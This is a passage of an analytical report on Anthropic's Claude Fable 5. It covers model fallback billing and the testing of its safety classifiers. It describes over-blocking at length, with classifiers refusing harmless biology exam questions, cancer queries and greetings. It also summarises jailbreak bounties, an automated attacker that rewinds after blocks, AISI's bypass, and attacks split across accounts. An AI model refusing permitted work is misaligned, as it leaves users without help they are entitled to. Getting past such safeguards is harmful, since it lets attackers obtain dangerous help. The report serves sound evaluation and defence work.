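Server-side fallback is the best choice for most developers who can use it. Companies that use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, need the middleware or their own code. Writing the retry by hand makes sense for a program that doesn't use an SDK or that has unusual rules, such as asking the user before switching models.

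Availability has changed since the launch. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also listed server-side fallback for Claude Platform on AWS, and the middleware didn't yet exist for Ruby or PHP. By August, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* listed server-side fallback only for the Claude API.

Message Batches, which process many requests in the background at half price, support neither server-side fallback nor fallback credit. A refused item in a batch comes back labeled "succeeded". The developer has to search the results for refusals and resubmit those items on another model.

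### Server-side fallback, step by step

To let another model answer if a request is flagged, the developer includes a `fallbacks` setting in the request and a header that opts in to the beta. At launch, developers had to name the substitute model, and Opus 4.8 was the only one available. Since July 24, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), they can set `fallbacks` to "default" instead. Anthropic then picks the substitute by category, because a model can be a safe substitute for one subject but not another.

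Naming the substitute models is still useful for a company that has tested one and doesn't want Anthropic to replace it. The list can hold up to three models, which the API tries in order, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only two permitted substitutes for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same two for Fable 5.2, the November model.

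A named list can go out of date without anyone noticing. Code written in launch week that names Opus 4.8 will keep sending biology questions to that model until the developer changes it, even though the Claude apps moved those questions to Opus 5 in July.

If a classifier flags the request, the API runs it on the substitute and returns a single response. The `model` field names the model that produced the answer. A `fallback` block in the content marks where one model stopped and the other took over, and in the current version it also records the category. The `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt with its token counts, and a `fallback_message` entry there means a substitute ran.

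That entry is the most reliable sign of a switch, because some later answers come from the substitute without a `fallback` block. The entry can also appear when the substitute refused, so the software has to check the stop reason too.

What happens to an unfinished answer depends on whether the software is streaming:

| When the flag comes | Streaming | Not streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The user waits through the flagged attempt, then sees the substitute's answer | The response contains only the substitute's answer |
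| Partway through | Fable 5's text stays, and the substitute continues from it | The API leaves out Fable 5's text, and the substitute starts again |

When a response is streamed, the first event lists Fable 5 as the model. If a flag comes partway through, software that reads the model name from that event will attribute the answer to Fable 5 even though Opus finished it.

Opus 4.8 receives only the text of the unfinished answer, not Fable 5's thinking, which Opus models can't read. If Fable 5 had begun an exploit before the flag, Opus 4.8 would receive the plan for it only if Fable 5 had written that plan into the answer.

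#### The next turn

Software that uses the API usually sends the whole conversation history back with each new message. After a fallback, it should return the text and keep the `fallback` block exactly where it was. If the flag came partway through, it should also remove Fable 5's thinking and any calls to the developer's own tools from before that block. Calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, can stay if their results came back. Moving or deleting the `fallback` block can make the API reject the request.

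After a fallback, the next message usually goes straight to the substitute. For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model answered and skips Fable 5 if the new request also includes `fallbacks`. It identifies the conversation by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the earlier messages, so it doesn't have to store the messages. At launch this worked only for non-streaming requests, but it now works for streaming requests too.

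Sending follow-up messages to Opus 4.8 is meant to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail, but harmless questions also go to the weaker model, as they do in the apps. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so software must handle the case where Fable 5 gets the next message, which will probably happen when a user returns after two hours.

### When fallback fails

Even with fallback switched on, a request can end in a refusal or a broken answer. The main causes are:

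- The substitute has reached its rate limit (the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time) or is overloaded. The API then skips the retry and returns Fable 5's refusal, sometimes with the name of a model to try directly. A company with many flagged requests needs enough capacity on Opus as well as on Fable 5.
- Every model in the chain declines. The software gets the last model's refusal and needs something sensible to show the user.
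- Fable 5 itself is overloaded. Fallback doesn't help here, because only a classifier flag triggers it.
- The software treats partial output as complete. Without fallback, a flag partway through can leave half a function or half a set of instructions, and a program that ignores the stop reason may save it as the finished work. Anthropic's advice is to discard it.
- Some part of the program sends requests without the `fallbacks` setting. No account-wide switch exists, and Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and subagents often build their own requests. A retry button is a particularly bad place to forget the setting, since people press it after a refusal.
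- The software sends the same request to Fable 5 again, which usually produces another refusal.

At launch, the API also returned a refusal instead of retrying if the flag came after a server tool had run within the request.

Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for when the gap between the two counts grows. If 500 requests in a day are refused and only 300 of them get an answer from a fallback model, 200 users have probably received no answer.

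### What Anthropic charges for a refusal

On June 2, a week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals on the Claude API that came before any output. On September 24, it announced that it was resuming the charge for these refusals in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, on every platform. Refusals before output in the other categories are still free. If a request is flagged partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever Fable 5 had already written, as was also true in June.

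Anthropic also changed how refusals affect customers' rate limits. In June, a refusal before any output didn't count against them, but by November it did, even in the free categories. A company that gets many false flags therefore has less capacity left for its other requests.

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This makes some sense, because an attacker could previously try thousands of versions of a prompt without paying for the refused ones. Anthropic chose these three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them.

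However, if only a small share of customers ask about biology, the total number of false biology flags could be small even if a working biologist got one every day. Anthropic gave no figures with the announcement. Professional biologists are the most likely to be affected by a mistaken `bio` flag, and they were already getting the least from Fable 5.

The charge can also fall more heavily on honest users than on attackers, because it depends on the length of the conversation. At Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens, a refused prompt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. Ten thousand failed attempts would cost $100, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one. An honest user with a long conversation can pay far more than a cent for a single mistaken flag.

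The `reasoning_extraction` charge could be expensive for a developer who doesn't know about it. If an old template asks for the model's private reasoning in every reply, every request could be refused and still billed, and server-side fallback won't retry the refused requests.

### Fallback credit

A switch can also cost extra because of prompt caching. The API can store the processed form of a long conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each new message. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading from this cache usually costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price for a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache.

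Each model has its own cache, so when a conversation moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the API has to write all of it into Opus 4.8's cache, even though the customer has already paid to cache it for Fable 5. Fallback credit removes this extra cost by billing the retry as if the conversation had been on Opus 4.8 from the start.

Server-side fallback and the middleware apply the credit automatically. A developer who writes the retry by hand has to opt in with a header, copy a token (a code that stands for the credit) from the refusal into the retry, and send the retry within five minutes from the same organization and workspace. The retry can use a different model and output length limit, but its instructions, messages and tools must exactly match those in the refused request.

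The exact-match rule is easy to break by accident. Removing Fable 5's old thinking from the history is harmless in an ordinary retry but makes the credit fail. Changing the beta headers also makes it fail, and the error message wrongly suggests that the text has changed. If the API keeps rejecting the credit, the developer can drop it and pay full price for the retry. If the flag came partway through an answer, the developer can often add the unfinished text to the retry, and Opus will continue from there.

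Some refusals don't include a credit token. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a refusal on Bedrock lacks the token if the refused request didn't read anything from the cache.

### A worked example

For example, a user might send a short message in a 200,000-token conversation that is already in Fable 5's cache. A classifier flags the message before Fable 5 produces any output, and the software retries it on Opus 4.8.

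Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective August 31, lists these prices per million tokens: $1.00 to read Fable 5's cache, $0.50 to read Opus 4.8's, and $6.25 to write to Opus 4.8's five-minute cache. The conversation is a fifth of a million tokens, so each price has to be divided by five. Leaving out the new message and the answer, the costs are:

| | `cyber` flag | `bio` flag |
|---|---|---|
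| Flagged attempt on Fable 5 | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Retry on Opus 4.8 with credit | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| **Total with credit** | **$0.10** | **$0.30** |
| Flagged attempt on Fable 5 | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Retry on Opus 4.8 without credit | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| **Total without credit** | **$1.25** | **$1.45** |

In June, the `bio` column would have matched the `cyber` column. Retrying the biology question would cost the same on Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8, because the two models have the same prices. With a one-hour cache, the retry without credit would cost $2.00.

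For a conversation still in the cache, forgetting to use the credit costs $1.15, much more than the September charge of $0.20. But the charge grows if Fable 5's cache has expired. Suppose a biologist using Bedrock returns to the conversation after lunch. Fable 5 has to write all 200,000 tokens to its cache again, at $12.50 per million. A classifier then flags the new message, and the biologist pays $2.50 for the refusal. Because the request read nothing from the cache, it earns no credit, so the retry costs another $1.25. The total is $3.75, compared with $1.25 if Anthropic had not charged for the refusal.

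Reading a cached conversation costs less on newer models. On Fable 5.2 it costs $0.20 per million tokens, so a mistaken `bio` flag on the same 200,000 tokens would add 4 cents to the bill instead of 20.

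## Testing whether the classifiers can be bypassed

Anthropic charges for some refused requests because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until one version gets past the classifiers. Before the launch, the company tested how hard it would be to bypass the cybersecurity classifiers, using its own staff, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and paid outside testers.

A failed attack shows only that one attacker didn't succeed in the time available. In the system card, Anthropic therefore set out to measure how much effort and expertise an attacker would need to bypass the classifiers, and how many attempts it would take. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

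When Fable 5 fails at a task such as writing ransomware, a test also has to show whether the safeguards stopped it or the task was too hard. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure by Fable 5 was very likely due to the safeguards. The tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. The drawback is that these are not the tasks for which Fable 5 is uniquely dangerous.

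Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. Suppose an attack has ten steps that Fable 5 would normally refuse to help with, and each task-specific jailbreak takes an expert five days to develop. The attacker needs 50 days of expert work, some of which may have to be redone for the next target. An attacker only has to develop a universal jailbreak once, and whoever develops it can share it with people who could not have done so.

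### The tests before the launch

| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts by June 5 | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions and parts of longer tasks |
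| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The public bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, produced the most impressive number, 100,000 attempts. Many of these were probably small variations on earlier ones, since Anthropic estimated that they represented about 1,000 hours of work, or 36 seconds per attempt. Both successes were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and both had to be tailored to the particular question.

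Participants in the two bounties also had fewer options than a real attacker. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but strict checks on participants and a short schedule kept it small. It was also so hard that Anthropic began paying people by the hour to keep them interested.

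Anthropic built the automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and let it rewind or start again whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its ordinary safeguards. This is the best evidence that the new classifiers made a large difference, because the attacker and tasks were the same for all three models. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But a more capable attacker would probably have done better.

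The 57% is also awkward because Opus 4.8 receives the flagged requests. Someone who wanted these particular tasks done would have had much more success by choosing Opus 4.8 from the start. Anthropic can accept this because older models could do the tasks too, but it means the fallback design depends more on Opus 4.8's limited abilities than on its safeguards.

AISI's results are the least reassuring. Its testers tried the launch version of the safeguards and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent. They couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task, but they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

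AISI warned that these times don't show how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The result was mixed by Anthropic's own standard of several days. The classifiers failed almost immediately on single questions but weren't bypassed on complete tasks in the time AISI had to test them.

Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI probably got a different result because it developed a new attack. A company can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks, so resistance to those poorly predicts how the classifiers will do against new attacks from a skilled team.

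Much of the other testing used Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a different probe, or with safeguards that Anthropic describes only as very similar. This is a reasonable way to test the classifiers, but it understates what a successful attacker would gain. Trajectory Labs, for example, got the safeguarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 completes about ten times as many such exploits as Opus 4.8, so the same bypass could be far more useful if it worked on Fable 5. Trajectory Labs had developed the bypass against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

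Two other companies had no success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware. ALICE couldn't complete any of its tasks, although it found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems right for universal jailbreaks and long, complex attacks, but it is too strong for single questions, given what AISI achieved in a few hours.

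### The Amazon report and the export-control order

Within days of the launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken the safeguards, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration didn't bypass the classifiers.

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, effective immediately.

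The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government evidently thought the bypass serious enough to cut off foreign users at once, including from Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly, since Anthropic had kept models of this strength from the public until it was confident in its safeguards, and outsiders got past them within three days of the release. Officials may not have been able to tell that day how much more the technique could unlock.

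Anthropic argued that the technique had unlocked very little. It said the technique bypassed only the safety margin and involved routine defensive work, and that weaker models had done the same in its tests. In a post that Willison linked to, the security researcher Katie Moussouris also criticized the order, arguing that the controls harmed American cyber defense.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what someone could have obtained by using the same technique on harder software, where Fable 5 might find flaws that weaker models can't. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its account of the episode included no results from tests on harder software.

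Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let a group of US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

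Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary includes no figures. If the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government imposed the order. Anthropic doesn't give the dates of CAISI's tests, so officials may have imposed the order before they had the results.

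As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so officials can have them tested independently. It also set up a public program for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks, and said it was forming a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

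Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was an emergency. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

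The rating depends on four criteria. Anthropic's draft doesn't rate the Amazon finding, but the published facts suggest roughly how it would score:

| Criterion | A high score means | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do far more than with existing tools | Zero, if weaker models really could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of targets or tasks | Probably low, because it found several flaws but opened only one kind of task |
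| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Unclear from one demonstration |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily get hold of the technique | Low at first if few people knew it, high once it was public |

Raters add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it if, for example, the technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, they stop at that score and assign CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

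On Anthropic's account, the finding that led to the suspension of both models would get the lowest possible rating. This follows sensibly from the idea that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something new, but it also makes the rating depend on how carefully raters measure capability gain. The gain is zero if they consider only the flaws in the Amazon report, but it could be large if the same technique also led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find. Raters should therefore try a technique on hard targets before they call it harmless, especially when a company is rating a jailbreak of its own product.

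Researchers who report jailbreaks have complained about leaving that judgment to the companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave, draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers. It says the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would make these disputes clearer but won't settle them unless someone besides the developer can do the scoring.

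The scale is not yet an established standard. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had proposed a rating system styled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does.

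### Later tests by outsiders

The most useful independent comparison came from FAR.AI in July. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones. Unlike the tests in Anthropic's cybersecurity chapter, theirs also covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

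| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, if one exists. The figure for Grok 4.5 was $58.

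FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Anthropic's automated attacker had completed more than half its tasks on Opus 4.8, so FAR.AI's test seems too easy to show how much stronger Fable 5's safeguards are. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are among the most powerful, and present the test as a minimum standard.

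Even for the kinds of attack the researchers included, finding no working jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations doesn't rule out that many exist. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. The researchers counted more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included adaptive attacks in a broader test, which used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. For the two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models, the success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

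Most of these requests fall outside the subjects that trigger a fallback, so the overall rates mainly reflect the models' training and other safeguards. For exploit development and ransomware, the success rate was near zero on both Fable models but not on Opus 4.8, as one would expect if the cybersecurity classifiers were working. Fable 5.1's worse overall result is harder to interpret, because Franco used a newer attacking model against it.

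In this test, Fable 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 mainly because something often stopped it from replying, and much less because its replies were more careful. Under the stronger attack, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. When the models did reply, the attack succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8.

### Looking for misuse across many requests

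A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so an attacker may split a task across many conversations or accounts, each of which looks harmless. To help detect this, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Some outside evaluators objected to this rule.

Suppose 20 accounts each ask for help with a different small piece of one intrusion over two weeks. With a month of stored traffic, Anthropic's staff can notice that the pieces belong together, close the accounts and use the examples to improve the classifiers. They would have nothing to compare if Anthropic deleted each conversation as soon as it ended.

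Stored traffic also helps against an attacker who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts at the Amazon technique still got past the July classifier, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But they would also leave about 99 flagged requests, which together are a much clearer sign of bad intentions than any single request. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can also search the previous month's traffic to see whether anyone has already used it.

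People can't read all of this traffic, so Anthropic needs software to choose what they should check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction telling the model to assess the conversation. The model reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

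On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, or about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, so the priority score matters a great deal. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, not the share of all misuse that Anthropic catches. A jailbreak that makes a harmful task look innocent to the model could also distort its assessment.

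Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is a good argument for checking conversations afterwards, but the misuse had already been happening by then. Some of it may have been on subjects that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover.

Detecting a jailbreak after the fact can't undo the attacker's having received an answer. The 30-day limit also means that if someone uses a jailbreak once and keeps it secret for two months, Anthropic will no longer have the conversation by the time it learns what to look for.

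## Measuring how often harmless requests are caught

Anthropic published detailed tests of whether dangerous cybersecurity requests could get past Fable 5's classifiers, but much less information about how often the classifiers stopped harmless ones. On launch day, it gave one overall figure, saying that the classifiers flagged requests in less than 5% of sessions. By the next day, users were posting examples that made this figure hard to believe.

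### The first complaints

Some of those users said that basic prompts about cancer had triggered the safeguards. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes what happened when a reporter, Kelsey Vlamis, tested this. Vlamis asked Fable 5 to explain how cancer misinformation spreads online and what some of the types of cancer are. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and showed a notice before answering. The question about misinformation is closer to media studies than to biology, so the classifier seems to have reacted more to the subject of cancer than to what Vlamis wanted to know.

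Silicon Canals reported that The Verge and Business Insider had also seen Fable 5 hand over "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Business Insider's article mentions only cancer, so the mitochondria question presumably came from The Verge. On June 10, Understanding AI got the same result with "What is protein?"

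The notice Vlamis saw warned that Fable 5's safety measures cover "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may catch normal content. A spokesperson told Business Insider that Anthropic had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work. By the evening of June 10, according to The Register, a spokesperson had acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict and said Anthropic was working to reduce false positives for biological research.

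The most widely repeated complaint came from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The Register quoted his post and named him. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) attributes the complaint to an immunology professor, and Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes it to an unnamed user. The three reports almost certainly describe the same complaint, but Business Insider's test independently supports it.

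Two Claude Code users were switched to Opus 4.8 after a one-word greeting. Mike Famulare typed "hello!" and another user typed "hi". *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* reports that Fable 5 returned the second user's greeting before a classifier moved the conversation to Opus 4.8. The cases have separate bug report numbers on GitHub, so they seem to be independent.

If Famulare was right to blame hidden background material, such material, rather than the greetings, could also have triggered the classifiers in the "hi" case. A list of the messages people typed can therefore make the classifiers look more random than they were, though the user still loses the stronger model over nothing dangerous.

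Most of the other complaints were about ordinary work close to a withheld subject:

- The Register listed bug reports about editing the résumé of an application security architect and about software for managing laboratories that don't do research.
- *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* mentions a botanist who was calculating photosynthesis and a developer who was checking the security of their own code.
- Developments Today, which retells an article from Fast Company, adds RNA sequencing data from sheep and, less explicably, shopping lists.
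- Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, complained that the filters often blocked even medical questions, in a post that Reece (2026) quoted.

Complaints like these show what kinds of harmless request the classifiers could catch, but not how often it happened, because people rarely post about requests that worked. The Register cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users worldwide. Even at the low end of that range, if one in a thousand users had hit a false flag that week, 18,000 people would have been affected.

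A single example can also go out of date quickly. A day after Fable 5 handed "What is protein?" to Opus 4.8, Understanding AI asked again and got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier overnight, or the question may have been so close to the classifier's threshold that a small difference between the sessions changed the result.

### A test with 120 exam questions

In June, an anonymous tester tried to measure the rate directly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that researchers often use to test language models. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 test questions in each of eight subjects, each in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the answer's letter. Opus 4.8 got the same 120 questions in the same way.

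The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%) on Fable 5 and none on Opus 4.8. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
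| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The blocked questions were plainly harmless. One was about natural selection in a population of giraffes, and another was about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after intense exercise. A chemistry question was about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium, a standard exercise in thermodynamics.

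The result for high-school biology is strong even though the sample is small. If the classifiers blocked 78% of such questions, they would block 15 in a row only about 2.4% of the time (0.78^15). Rates below 78% would make the result even less likely, so it is reasonable to rule them out. The test doesn't establish that the classifiers blocked every biology question, because at a true rate of 90% they would still block 15 in a row about one time in five.

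The tester emphasized that the classifiers blocked introductory biology more often than virology, the subject they were presumably meant to catch. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because if both subjects had the same true block rate, chance alone would produce one this large about one time in ten. Some of the virology questions may also have been about public health, which a classifier could be less likely to flag as laboratory work.

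Anthropic mostly intended the biology blocks that *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* calls a "mis-fire". In August, Anthropic wrote that it had known the launch version would produce many false positives for people asking about biology. The high-school questions were false positives because they were harmless and the classifiers stopped them, but they aren't evidence that the classifiers malfunctioned. The test is most useful as outside confirmation of how broad the deliberate block was.

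The zero for computer security is harder to interpret. It could mean that the cybersecurity classifiers were much more precise, or only that they respond more to code and commands than to questions about concepts, as the tester also suggested. The complaints from developers make the second explanation more likely. Fifteen exam questions can't rule out a false-positive rate of 20% even on exam questions, and they are almost no evidence of how often harmless requests would be flagged during a day of debugging. Anthropic also added another cybersecurity classifier in July that flags more routine coding, so the result doesn't show how the later version performs.

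The test has several other limits:

- The tester has no stated affiliation, and nobody seems to have repeated the test, although the page describes the questions and scripts needed to do so.
- Taking the first 15 questions in each subject isn't the same as taking a random sample. The ranges in the table allow for luck but not for anything unusual about those 15 questions.
- All the questions were multiple-choice. People who use Fable 5 for biology mostly ask open questions, upload papers or analyze data.
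- The tester used one version of Claude Code (2.1.161) over a short period. The page warns that Anthropic could change the classifiers at any time without changing the model.

The background material that Claude Code sends with every question is unlikely to have caused any of the flags. The 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security also went through Claude Code, and the classifiers flagged none of them.

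The biggest difference from ordinary use is that when a question was flagged, the client returned an error message about Anthropic's usage policy instead of handing the question to Opus 4.8. A student using the Claude app with default settings would have got an answer to the giraffe question. The test therefore measures how often the classifiers flagged questions, and would badly overstate how often app users went without an answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 43 of the blocked questions when the tester sent them to it directly.

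### How 5% of sessions can include nearly all of biology

Fable 5's classifiers could block nearly every biology question and still trigger in less than 5% of sessions, because most people don't ask about biology. If 4,000 of 100,000 sessions touch on biology, and the classifiers flag all of those and nothing else, the overall rate is 4%. That is within Anthropic's figure, even though a biology teacher would be flagged every time they asked about their subject.

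The rate also depends on whether it is measured per request, per session or per person. In the same invented example, each session has 20 requests, and one request in each biology session triggers a flag. The sessions come from 20,000 people with five sessions each.

| What someone might want to know | What to count | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a single request flagged? | Flagged requests out of 2,000,000 | 0.2% |
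| How likely is a typical session to be interrupted? | Sessions with a flag out of 100,000 | 4% |
| How many customers are affected? | People flagged at least once out of 20,000 | 4–20% |
| Can a biology teacher rely on getting Fable 5? | Biology sessions with a flag out of 4,000 | 100% |

The share of customers varies because the biology sessions could come from 800 biologists or from 4,000 people who each asked about biology once. Anthropic would want to know which, since 800 people who can hardly use the product need a different remedy from 4,000 who were briefly annoyed.

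The rate per request can also understate how much work moves from Fable 5 to Opus. If the classifiers flagged the first request of each biology session in the Claude apps and nobody switched back to Fable 5, Opus would answer all 20 requests in each session. That is 80,000 requests, or 4% of the total, even though the classifiers flagged only 0.2%.

None of the rates in the table is strictly a false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic's session figure doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. The Register noted that it was unclear whether the real false-positive rate was above or below 5%, and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when asked to quantify it. On Anthropic's data, the share of sessions with a false flag must be below 5%, because the share with any flag is below 5%. The false-positive rate for harmless biology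 requests was probably close to 100%.

The 5% figure must also rest on data from before the general release, because Anthropic published it in the post that announced the model. The post doesn't say whose sessions were counted or how long a session lasted. The early users it names include Stripe, a payments company, and the financial firms Hebbia and IMC, which have little reason to ask about cells or viruses. If students and doctors made up a larger share of the public than of the early users, the rate would have risen after launch. The figure may well have remained accurate, but the launch post alone isn't enough to show that.

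Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, and that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. Silicon Canals reversed the figure, quoting Anthropic as writing that the safeguards trigger "in more than 95% of sessions".

### Why the official refusal rate was 0.01%

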